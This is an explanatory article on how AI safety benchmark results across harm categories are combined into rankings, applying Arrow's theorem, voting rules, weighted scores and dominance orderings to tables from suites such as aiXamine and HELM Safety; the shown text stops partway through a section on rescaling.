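# Combining AI safety results across harm categories: voting theorems, weighted scores and Pareto orderings

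## What a safety suite measures and why its results get combined

A safety suite is a set of tests that researchers run on several AI models to measure how often each one does something unsafe. The designers group the tests into categories by kind of harm or safety property, such as privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), and each model gets a score in each category. Many people want to know which model is safest overall, but the category scores don't settle that by themselves, because models rarely rank in the same order in every category. The model that is best at protecting personal data may be the worst at resisting jailbreaks. To rank all the models in a single order, someone has to decide how far strength in one category makes up for weakness in another.

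### From prompts to a score table

*AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on a safety suite from the nonprofit MLCommons, describes the usual steps. The official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. Half imitate a naive user who asks outright, and the other half imitate a user who knows a little about safety training and adds a misleading excuse. A panel of language models labels each response as violating or not violating a written standard, and the percentage of violating responses is the model's score for that hazard. The overall score is the percentage of violating responses across all hazards, which equals the plain average of the twelve hazard scores because each hazard has the same number of prompts. MLCommons then converts the scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference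 system. A model with at most half the reference's violation rate gets Very Good, and one with at least three times the reference's rate gets Poor.

Such scores are weaker measures of harm than they appear. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the share of passes and failures as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. A refusal rate also leaves out how often real users make the request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of self-harm and hate prompts on one suite (97.8% and 95.1%). But when Yu and colleagues multiplied its failure rates by how often such requests appear in a collection of real conversations, they got about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures per 100,000 queries. A category's score can also include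 other kinds of harm. *AILuminate* counts an unsafe response under the category of its prompt, so if a defamation prompt draws out help with a crime, the failure is counted as defamation.

Once every model has a score in every category, the results fit in a score table with one row per model and one column per category. Signs are flipped where necessary so that a higher number always means safer. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) formally treats a benchmark as a rule that turns such a table into an ordering of the models. People disagree about which rule to use, and about whether to use one at all.

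*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reports the results of 46 tests on 121 models. It groups the tests into nine categories, which it calls services. Four concern ordinary use: whether the model gets facts right (hallucination), writes code without security holes (code security), turns down harmful requests (safety alignment) and answers harmless ones (over-refusal, where a high score means few needless refusals). Three test the model under stress: with jailbreaks, with small changes of wording meant to trip it up (adversarial robustness), and with text in unfamiliar styles such as Shakespearean English (out-of-distribution robustness). The last two are privacy and fairness.

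Here are five of the rows.

| Model | Hallucination | Code security | Safety alignment | Over-refusal | Jailbreak robustness | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Privacy | Fairness and bias | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 82.7 | 74.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
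| Claude-4.5 | 80.8 | 70.3 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 98.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 73.1 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 51.4 | 62.6 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| Phi-4 | 58.4 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 87.3 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 |

"GPT-5" here refers to the smaller gpt-5-mini, "Gemini 3" to a preview of the Flash version, and "Claude-4.5" to Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all five, so the numbers illustrate how the methods work rather than how current models rank. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a suite from July, already covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

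Each of the five models has the group's top score in at least one category. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, comes last overall but first in safety alignment. GPT-5 comes first overall but fourth in both privacy and safety alignment.

The overall column is the plain average of the nine categories, and each category score is the plain average of its tests. This gives more weight to tests in smaller categories. Hallucination has seven tests and out-of-distribution robustness has one, so the single robustness test counts as much toward the overall score as all seven hallucination tests combined. Deniz and colleagues also put every test on a common scale, but a point on one test may not mean the same as a point on another. One of the privacy tests measures the correlation between the model's judgments and people's. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the team rescales them to run from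 0 to 100, so a model with zero correlation would still get 50.

A second suite won't necessarily settle how models rank on safety. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares 26 small language models on five safety suites, and a model that does well on one can rank much lower on another.

### What people do with a combined result

Companies that build on somebody else's model have to pick one, and Microsoft runs leaderboards in its Foundry catalog where they can compare models on quality, safety, cost and throughput. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a separate safety leaderboard there, along with a chart that plots safety against quality. These buyers need only one model, so the order of the lower-ranked models doesn't matter to them, and a chart that narrows the field to two or three candidates may be enough.

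A developer deciding whether to release a model may not be comparing it with any other model. *AILuminate* includes a single top-level grade for this kind of yes-or-no decision by people without technical training, such as whether to release, buy or permit a system. These decisions don't require a ranking, since two models can both pass or both fail. But the grade does depend on other models through the reference system, which MLCommons expects to get safer over time, so a model's grade could fall even if the model doesn't change.

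That would be a problem for the third use, tracking progress, which needs a scale that doesn't change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, reports that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on the MLCommons suite under standard use, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. Comparisons of this kind are mostly between conditions or years rather than between rival models. A score is more useful than a rank for this, since a model can improve and still fall in the ranking because others improved faster. Even scores can shift when the test changes. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the same 14 models, graded by the same judge, scored on average 0.06 lower on the modernized prompts than on the 2024 edition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

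Public comparison most clearly calls for a full ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies rather than models, but the problem is the same. Seven experts give letter grades on indicators in six domains, and the index also reports an overall grade and score. The institute wants to put companies' reputations at stake by making their safety practices visible and comparable. A full ranking suits that aim because it gives every company a place. But very small differences can decide the order. In the July 2026 edition, Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

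### Four ways to report a score table

A weighted score is the sum of a model's category scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Equal weights give the plain average. Each set of weights produces its own ordering, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes in its formal model. Deniz and colleagues found that their top-ranked model changes with the weights.

A voting rule uses only the order of the models within each category and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. A partial order may leave some pairs of models unranked. The usual version, based on dominance, ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. A category profile lists all of a model's scores without combining them, and a reader can check those scores against minimum standards.

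These can disagree even on a tiny table. Take three invented models and three categories.

| Model | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 58 | 78 |
| B | 66 | 64 | 82 |
| C | 62 | 61 | 80 |

With equal weights, A comes first at 78.0, followed by B at 70.7 and C at 67.7. Pairwise majority, a voting rule that ranks one model above another when it is ahead in more categories, gives the order B, C, A. B and C both beat A on jailbreaks and code, and B beats C in every category. A drops from first to last because its large lead in privacy counts no more than a one-point lead would. Mean win rate, another voting rule, ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win. It also puts B first, with five wins out of six, but A and C tie with two wins each.

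Dominance ranks B above C but does not rank A against either. The category profiles give no ranking. A reader who requires at least 60 in every category would reject A, because it scored 58 on jailbreaks, and accept B and C.

The arithmetic is correct in every case, but the methods differ on compensation, meaning whether a good score in one category can make up for a bad score in another. In the comparison with B, the table doesn't show whether 32 more points on privacy make up for 6 fewer on jailbreak resistance and 4 fewer on code security.

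### Categories as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the models are candidates and each task is a voter that ranks them. In a safety suite, the categories take the place of the tasks. The analogy lets benchmark designers draw on the large body of theory about elections, including Arrow's theorem, which limits what any method that uses only rankings can achieve. Zhang and Hardt also use it to sort existing benchmarks into those that average scores and those that combine only ranks.

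The analogy between harm categories and voters is imperfect in a few ways, the first of which concerns fairness. Voters are entitled to fair treatment, and voting rules appeal to people in large part because they provide it. A harm category has no such entitlement, so giving code security a small weight doesn't wrong the category. Any injustice would be to the people whom insecure code would hurt, and they are not the voters in this analogy.

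"One person, one vote" also fixes the size of an electorate, whereas the designers of a suite decide how many categories it has. In the *aiXamine* table, robustness has three votes out of nine and privacy has one. Two of the three robustness categories, adversarial and out-of-distribution, have a correlation of 0.75 across models, so they will often rank models similarly. If the designers split privacy into leaks of memorized data and handling of sensitive requests, it would have two votes, even if every model behaved the same as before.

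Categories also can't change their rankings as voters can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts Susan Hurley's argument that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options only one way. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, whose metrics behave systematically and have well-known trade-offs. On this view, a ranking method need not handle every possible combination of rankings. The nine categories above show some pattern of this kind. Models with better jailbreak robustness tend to refuse more harmless requests, though the correlation is a modest −0.39. Hurley's argument is most convincing for a fixed set of models, but a method that a suite adopts today must also handle future models, whose results are unknown.

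The last difference is that scores, unlike ranks on a ballot, show how far apart two models are. In the table, GPT-4o is ahead of Claude-4.5 in six of the nine categories, so pairwise majority ranks it higher. But GPT-4o leads by half a point in safety alignment, while Claude-4.5 leads by 47.1 points on jailbreaks and has a plain average two points higher.

That information shouldn't be discarded without a reason, but it helps only if points in one category can be meaningfully compared with points in another, a condition called comparability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economist Amartya Sen established the equivalent for people. Measuring how strongly each person prefers something doesn't get around the impossibility results unless those strengths can also be compared between people. GPT-4o's six leads total 33.6 points. Whether 47.1 points on jailbreaks outweigh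 them depends on how much a point matters in each category, which the percentages don't show.

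## What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found that majority votes between pairs of candidates can contradict each other, even with only three voters and three candidates. Here is his example with harm categories as the voters and three invented models as the candidates.

| Category | Safest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | X | Y | Z |
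| Jailbreak resistance | Y | Z | X |
| Code security | Z | X | Y |

Model X is ahead of model Y on privacy and code security, and Y is ahead of model Z on privacy and jailbreaks. X should therefore rank above Z, but Z is ahead of X on jailbreaks and code security. Whichever model a buyer picks, another is ahead of it in two of the three categories.

Cycles like this also occur in real results. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in HELM MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects that also records the speed and length of each model's answers. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was faster and more accurate than GPT-3.5, which in turn was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The team found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, although it searched many combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics. There is no cycle among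 the five *aiXamine* models. Pairwise majority ranks them GPT-5, Gemini 3, Phi-4, GPT-4o, Claude-4.5, which puts the model with the third-best average last.

### The conditions and the theorem

A cycle is a problem for one rule, and another rule might avoid it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could meet a short list of requirements that seem reasonable for any election. In terms of a safety suite, they are:

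- The method works for every possible pattern of category rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three models in one category, counting ties, so nine categories allow about 10.6 billion patterns.
- The result is always complete and transitive. It places every pair of models, with ties permitted, and if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- A model that is ahead of another in every category is ahead overall.
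- No category is a dictator, meaning a category in which being ahead always puts a model ahead overall, whatever happens in the other categories.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the categories order those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions if there are at least three models and at least two categories. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks that combine rankings.

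Any four of the conditions are much easier to satisfy than all five. Pairwise majority violates only transitivity. Mean win rate always produces an ordering but violates independence, and ranking the models by privacy alone violates only the ban on dictators. With only two models, majority rule meets all five conditions.

### Why the power to decide shrinks to one category

Zhang and Hardt adapt a proof about which sets of categories can force a result. A set is decisive if a model that is ahead of another in every category of the set always comes out ahead overall, whatever the results in the remaining categories. The set of all categories is decisive because the method respects unanimity. The main step is to show that any decisive set of two or more categories contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating that step leaves a single decisive category, which is a dictator.

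Condorcet's table shows how this works. Suppose privacy and code security together form a decisive set. X is ahead of Y in both, so X ranks above Y overall. The next step is to compare X and Z.

If the overall ranking puts X above Z, it follows privacy alone, since Z is ahead of X in the other two categories. Otherwise, Z is at least level with X overall, and X is above Y, so transitivity puts Z above Y. Z is ahead of Y only in code security, so in this case the overall ranking follows code security alone.

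Either way, the combined ranking agrees with one category against two others, though so far only for one pair of models in one table. Under independence, the combined order of a pair depends only on how each category orders that pair, so the result extends to every table in which each category orders these two models as it does here.

One more table extends this result to other pairs. Suppose privacy was the category that prevailed, for X over Z. Let the privacy order be X, Z, Y, and put Z first in every other category, with X and Y below it in any order. X is above Z overall because privacy prevails on that pair, and Z is above Y overall because it is above Y in every category. So X is above Y overall. The other categories could have had X and Y in either order, so by independence privacy alone settles that pair too. Similar tables cover the remaining pairs, which makes privacy a dictator.

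The same argument works for a decisive set of any size. We split the set into two groups. One group gets the privacy order from Condorcet's table, the other gets the code security order, and every category outside the set gets the jailbreak order. One of the two groups must then be decisive.

The proof relies heavily on independence, which extends a single result to all tables. It also needs the first condition, because it can involve constructing any table. People dispute these two conditions most often.

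### How a losing model can change the order at the top

Rank-based leaderboards commonly use mean win rate, so they break Arrow's independence condition. Zhang and Hardt show how by adding a fourth model to an example with three models and nine tasks. Each cell lists the models from best to worst.

| Tasks | Three models | With model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
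| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At the start, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for a total of ten wins. Model 2 also has ten wins, three against model 1 and seven against model 3. Model 3 has seven wins. The paper's formula counts each model among its own opponents, so it divides by 27 rather than 18, and models 1 and 2 tie at 10/27.

Model 4 then loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. That brings model 2 to 19/36 and model 1 to 16/36. The paper mistakenly gives 17/36 for model 1, but model 2 leads either way. Model 4 broke the tie even though the first three models are in the same order as before on every task and nobody would have a reason to choose model 4 over model 2.

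Switching to pairwise majority wouldn't help here because the results form a Condorcet cycle. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four.

The actual safety scores of the five *aiXamine* models show the same effect. With a tie counted as half a win, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 by 17 wins to 16.5 when Phi-4 is left out. Adding Phi-4, which has the lowest average of the five, puts Gemini 3 ahead by 23.5 to 23, because Gemini 3 beats Phi-4 in seven categories and GPT-5 beats it in only six. In HELM MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

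Arrow's own version of independence is slightly different, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the set of candidates stays fixed while the voters' rankings of them change. The encyclopedia's example uses the Borda count, which gives points for each place and, without ties, produces the same order as mean win rate. Suppose four models are ranked P, Q, R, S in one category and Q, P, R, S in two others. With four points for first place down to one for last, Q has 11 points and P has 10. If the developers of R and S then improve their models enough to overtake Q, but not P, in the first category, Q drops to 9 points and P moves ahead with 10, although neither P nor Q has changed.

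Some would say that R and S are relevant to how P and Q compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's argument that Arrow's condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense, such as how voters in the 2000 US election felt about Ralph Nader when the question is whether they preferred Gore to Bush. The argument has some force for benchmarks, because if twenty models fall between P and Q on privacy, the gap is probably larger than if none do. But if a suite has the scores, they give the gap directly, and there is no need to estimate it from other models.

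### Scores help only if they are comparable

A plain average uses the scores themselves, so Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it. It always gives a complete and transitive ordering, and no single category determines that ordering. Each model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding a model can't reverse the order of two others.

That looks like a complete escape, but as Sen proved in 1970, it works only if points in different categories are comparable.

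Arrow's theorem still applies to numerical scores if the scale of each harm category is arbitrary, so that anyone could stretch or shift one category's scores without touching the others. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes a scale in this way and loses no information. A defensible ranking shouldn't depend on such a choice. Gaps within a category can still be compared with each other: X's lead over Y might be twice Y's lead over Z. But as Roberts (2006) notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, a comparison like that involves a third option, which independence excludes. With only two models, a stretch and a shift can turn 98 and 66 into 67 and 66, or into any other pair of scores in the same order, so the scores show only which model is ahead.

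In the earlier example with invented models A and B, A has the higher average only because of its 32-point lead on privacy. Dividing every privacy score by ten shrinks that lead to 3.2 points and puts B ahead. The choice between these rankings is arbitrary unless there is a reason to prefer one privacy scale to the other.

Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's was meaningless, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* links to neoclassical economics. Sen instead distinguished different kinds of comparability and asked which rules each kind permits. Roberts sets out the main results, which carry over to a score table as follows.

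| What is comparable between categories | Methods that meet the other conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gaps between scores, but not their levels | Weighted sums |
| Levels, but not gaps | Judging each model by one of its scores, such as the lowest |

If score differences can be compared across harm categories, a ten-point gain on privacy can offset a loss in another category, and weighted sums are the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions. In voting, the weights must then be equal if all voters are to be treated alike. There is no similar reason to weight harm categories equally, so the weights for a safety suite still have to be chosen.

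When only levels are comparable, someone can judge that a 60 on privacy is worse than a 70 on jailbreaks, but not how much worse. The method must then judge each model by a single one of its scores. If it also treats the categories alike and gives a weak category at least as much weight as a strong one, that score has to be the lowest. This is the maximin rule, familiar from John Rawls's theory of justice. The lowest scores of the invented models are 64 for B, 61 for C and 58 for A, so maximin puts A last, while the average puts it first.

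If a suite has both kinds of comparability, more rules are possible, but Roberts shows that some sensible ones are still ruled out. Suppose a method for combining two categories treats scores of 60 and 60 as exactly as good as 50 and 80. Stretching both scales equally around 60 loses no information, so the method must also treat 60 and 60 as equal to 55 and 70, and to 40 and 100. Two points gained in the stronger category always make up for one lost in the weaker, however low the weaker score gets. A safety team might reasonably want each further point lost to count for more as a model approaches the dangerous end of the scale. To justify that, the team needs a fixed reference point, such as a score below which a model is unacceptable.

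Percentages are comparable across categories in the sense that a point is always one prompt in a hundred. But Zhang and Hardt point out that even when tasks have similar scales, improvement may be easier on one than on another, and an average then rewards progress on the easier task more. A designer who replaces half of the privacy prompts with harder ones changes what a privacy point means.

Grades are another way to add information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that ranks candidates by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The method doesn't require a measure of how far apart "good" and "acceptable" are, but the grades must mean the same thing to every voter. If voters could have very different thresholds for them, a similar impossibility result would apply. In a safety suite, "Very Good"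 on privacy would therefore have to be as safe as "Very Good" on jailbreaks. Another drawback for a safety suite is that a model with five excellent grades and four terrible ones counts as excellent.

### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated a very similar problem. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no neutral algorithm for weighing these criteria against each other, so two scientists could agree on all the facts and reasonably choose different theories. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), Okasha treats the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. This is the closest philosophical parallel to treating harm categories as voters.

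Okasha argues that Arrow's conditions are also reasonable for choosing between theories, and that this makes the problem worse than Kuhn believed. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable algorithms for making that choice, but if Arrow's theorem applies, there are none.

One way around the theorem is to accept a dictator. An empiricist might say that fit with the data always comes first and that simplicity and other criteria only break ties. Similarly, a safety evaluator could rank models by the most catastrophic kind of harm and use other categories only to break ties. This satisfies Arrow's other conditions. But Okasha objects that data are noisy, so it is unwise to let the slightest difference in fit override everything else. The objection applies at least as well to safety tests. If safety alignment were the dictator, GPT-4o's half-point lead over Claude-4.5 in that category would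 outweigh its 47-point deficit on jailbreaks.

Okasha favors Sen's way out, which is to use more information than rankings. Bayesian statistics already does this. It scores a hypothesis by multiplying its probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Both numbers are probabilities, so the sizes of the differences count. But with this extra information, many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, and scientists again face Kuhn's problem of choosing among them. The designers of a safety suite face the same problem. If points are comparable, any set of positive weights satisfies the conditions, and the theorem doesn't help the designers choose one.

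Okasha also describes a case where separate scales do not bring back the impossibility. If every criterion has a true zero and no negative scores, percentage changes are comparable across criteria even where points are not. Multiplying the scores then works, because doubling every privacy score doubles every model's product without changing their order. For safety scores, though, the ranking can depend on whether zero means no successes or no failures. Suppose one model scores 99 and 50 out of 100 in two categories and another scores 90 and 56. The products are 4,950 and 5,040, so the second model is slightly ahead. Multiplying the failure rates instead gives 1 × 50 = 50 and 10 × 44 = 440, which puts the first model far ahead, since lower is better. Some scores also have no true zero, such as the rescaled correlation in the *aiXamine* privacy category.

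Several replies followed. Stegenga, in a paper also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that Sen's remedy works for theories, because scientists can seldom compare a gain in one virtue with a loss in another. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, sees little disagreement, because he had claimed only that the remedy is available in some cases. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes scoring theories in shared verbal categories, and Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, returns to grades.

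Michael Morreau attacks the first condition instead. He argues that if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so it makes no sense to demand a method that could handle the reverse order. Without that demand, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. Okasha accepts the objection to the condition but not that it avoids the impossibility, which also holds for many smaller collections of patterns. John Weymark found that a method does exist with two criteria, no ties and one criterion's ranking fixed. Even then, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair among any three theories.

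Morreau's objection, like Hurley's about moral criteria, is weaker for a suite that must also rank future models. Zhang and Hardt state their theorem for any list of models, so a different pattern can come from different models without the same models having to behave differently. The proof also doesn't need all 10.6 billion patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof needs every possible pattern only for some set of three candidates. Correlations between categories make some patterns rare but not impossible, although strong enough restrictions on which patterns can occur do make majority rule workable.

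Judging only a single table of results doesn't necessarily avoid impossibility. There are impossibility theorems for a single table too, which replace independence with neutrality. Neutrality requires that if the categories order two pairs of models in the same way, the overall result must also order them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strict for societies, where facts other than preferences, such as who is rich and who is poor, ought to count. Neutrality is harder to reject for a benchmark, which shouldn't treat two models differently because of their names. These theorems apply only if the table contains enough variety, and a small one may not.

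### What each approach gives up

Ranking by dominance meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. Calling the unranked models tied would make the ranking complete, but the ties would not be transitive. If B dominates C and A is unranked against both, A would tie with each of them even though B ranks above C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Allan Gibbard that if a method allows such ties and meets Arrow's other conditions, there must be a group of voters who each have a veto. Under dominance, every category has a veto, because a model that is worse than its rival in any one category can't rank above it.

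Minimum standards sort models into those that pass and those that fail. Treating that as a ranking would violate unanimity. With a standard of 60 in every category, B and C both pass and would tie, even though B is better in all three.

| Approach | Condition it gives up | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Independence in Arrow's form, because the sizes of the gaps also count | Someone must justify comparing points and choose the weights |
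| Voting rule: pairwise majority | Transitivity | The result can be a cycle |
| Voting rule: mean win rate | Independence | A third model can change the order of two others |
| Partial order by dominance | Completeness | Some pairs stay unranked |
| Category profile with minimum standards | An overall ordering of any kind | Readers learn which models pass, but not which is safest |

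## The case for a single weighted score

Choosing one model means deciding which weaknesses to accept in return for which strengths. A weighted score makes that decision explicit and ranks every model. Under a weighted score, unlike mean win rate, a third model can never reverse the order of two others. This was one reason Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center behind the HELM leaderboards, switched from mean win rate to the mean score in its HELM Capabilities leaderboard. The other was that a small change in a score can swap two models' ranks and so change their win rates.

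### Expected harm as a weighted sum

The best argument for adding up category scores is that the total can estimate how much harm a model would do. Suppose a company knows what share of its users' queries falls into each category (the exposure), how often each model fails on such queries, and how bad a typical failure is (the severity). Then:

expected harm per query = the sum, over all categories, of exposure × failure rate × severity

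If a category score is 100 minus the percentage of failures, ranking models by expected harm gives the same order as a weighted score in which each category's weight is its exposure times its severity. This holds even if failures in different categories tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But total harm must be the sum of the harms from each category. If a privacy failure does more damage when the model also writes insecure code, the formula leaves out the extra damage.

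Yu and colleagues, who estimated Claude 3 Haiku's self-harm and hate failures, did the same calculation for two more categories. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it, following their formula.

| Category | Share of queries | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 1 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 4.9% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 19.4% | 153 |
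| Sexual content | 5.93% | 15.2% | 901 |

The paper prints figures equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these don't match its formula, which puts the two categories in the opposite order.

Queries about sexual content are about 119 times as common as queries about self-harm, so one point on the sexual content score represents about 119 times as many failures as one point on the self-harm score. A plain average gives both points the same weight, which is correct only if a self-harm failure is about 119 times as bad as a sexual content failure. Some people might accept that ratio, but people who use a plain average have probably never considered it.

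Exposure can also decide which of two models is safer. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested nine models in *HELM Safety* on harmful requests, both as written and with an automatically generated string of text that tends to get past safety training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 without the attack and 0.625 with it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.849 and 0.765. Haiku is therefore safer if fewer than about 31% of harmful requests come with such an attack, and GPT-4o mini is safer above that. A defender of weighted scores would say the ranking should change in this way, because the right weight depends on how often people attack the model, which a company can try to measure.

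A score for comparing models has to use the same exposure figures for all of them. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard responses to suicide-attempt scenarios 12.5% of the time. But they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 at about 14 times that from Claude, because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the use and Claude 3%. A public health agency might want that number, but it doesn't help a school choose between the two, since the same students would use either one.

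### When preferences allow a sum

Few suites have good figures for exposure or severity. Multi-attribute decision theory, which studies choices between options that differ in several respects, offers another way to justify a sum. It starts from a person's preferences and asks when a formula like this one can represent them:

V = w₁v₁(s₁) + w₂v₂(s₂) + … + wₙvₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is a model's score in the first category, v₁ converts that score into a value, and w₁ is the category's weight. With this conversion, the step from 98 to 99 can matter more than the step from 58 to 59. In an ordinary weighted score, every point within a category has the same value.

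The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that such a formula exists if at least three categories matter to the person and the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and preferentially independent. If only two categories matter, a further condition is needed. Preferential independence means that when two models have the same scores in some categories, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared scores are.

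Suppose a buyer comparing two models would give up 5 points of code security for 10 points of privacy when both models resist jailbreaks well. Preferential independence requires the buyer to make the same trade when both resist them badly. But if the privacy tests use ordinary prompts and anyone can jailbreak the model, a high privacy score offers less protection, and the buyer might prefer to keep the code security. Suites like *aiXamine*, which list jailbreak robustness alongside privacy and code security, can have this problem. Their designers could reduce it by measuring each harm with and without attacks and weighting the two results by how common attacks are.

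In the ordinary weighted score, the weights determine how many points in one category make up for a loss in another. If privacy has a weight of 2 and code security a weight of 1, gaining one point in privacy makes up for losing two in code security. When setting weights, it's therefore better to ask how many points of code security someone would give up for ten points of privacy than to ask how important privacy is, which is too vague.

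Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives an example with four broad risk categories. On a 100-point scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 5 points on content safety and by 2 on societal risks, and they tie on legal and rights-related risks. GPT-5 leads by 17 on system and operational risks, which gives it the higher average, 93 to 90. If the other three categories have equal weights, GPT-5 stays ahead as long as a point in system and operational risks is worth more than about 0.41 points in each of the others, and a buyer can at least form an opinion about whether it is.

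### What HELM Safety and DeepSight average

HELM Safety takes the plain mean of five benchmark scores, each from 0 to 1. BBQ is a multiple-choice test for social bias. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 clearly unsafe requests, HarmBench has harder ones, and AnthropicRedTeam uses people's attempts to draw out harmful behavior. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so it also penalizes needless refusals.

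Weighting the benchmarks equally gives some harms more weight than others. Four of the five benchmarks test for violence and only two test for fraud, according to the classification that Kaiyom and colleagues use.

The method was the same in the October 2025 version, whose results appear in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025):

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
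|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The leaderboard is still online, but according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026.

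*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranks models by their average safety rate across all datasets. It sorts the text models into four tiers: above 0.77, 0.74 to 0.76, 0.71 to 0.74, and below 0.71. The middle tiers are so narrow that a change of 0.03 could move a model to another tier. Two of the eight named text datasets, HaluEval and MedHallu, test for hallucination, so hallucination counts twice in the average. DeepSight reports needless refusals separately from the ranking, whereas in HELM Safety they lower the average.

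*A Safety Report*, another evaluation of models released in 2026, also leads with average safe rates of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these averages accounts for how common or severe each harm is.

### Changing a scale changes the weights

Doubling all the scores in a category has the same effect on a weighted sum as doubling the category's weight, so designers can change the real weights without changing the official ones. *aiXamine*, for example, rescales its correlation test by mapping the full range of correlations onto 0 to 100. The designers could just as sensibly have multiplied the correlation by 100 and treated anything negative as zero. Here are two invented models, with equal weights for the correlation test and one other test.

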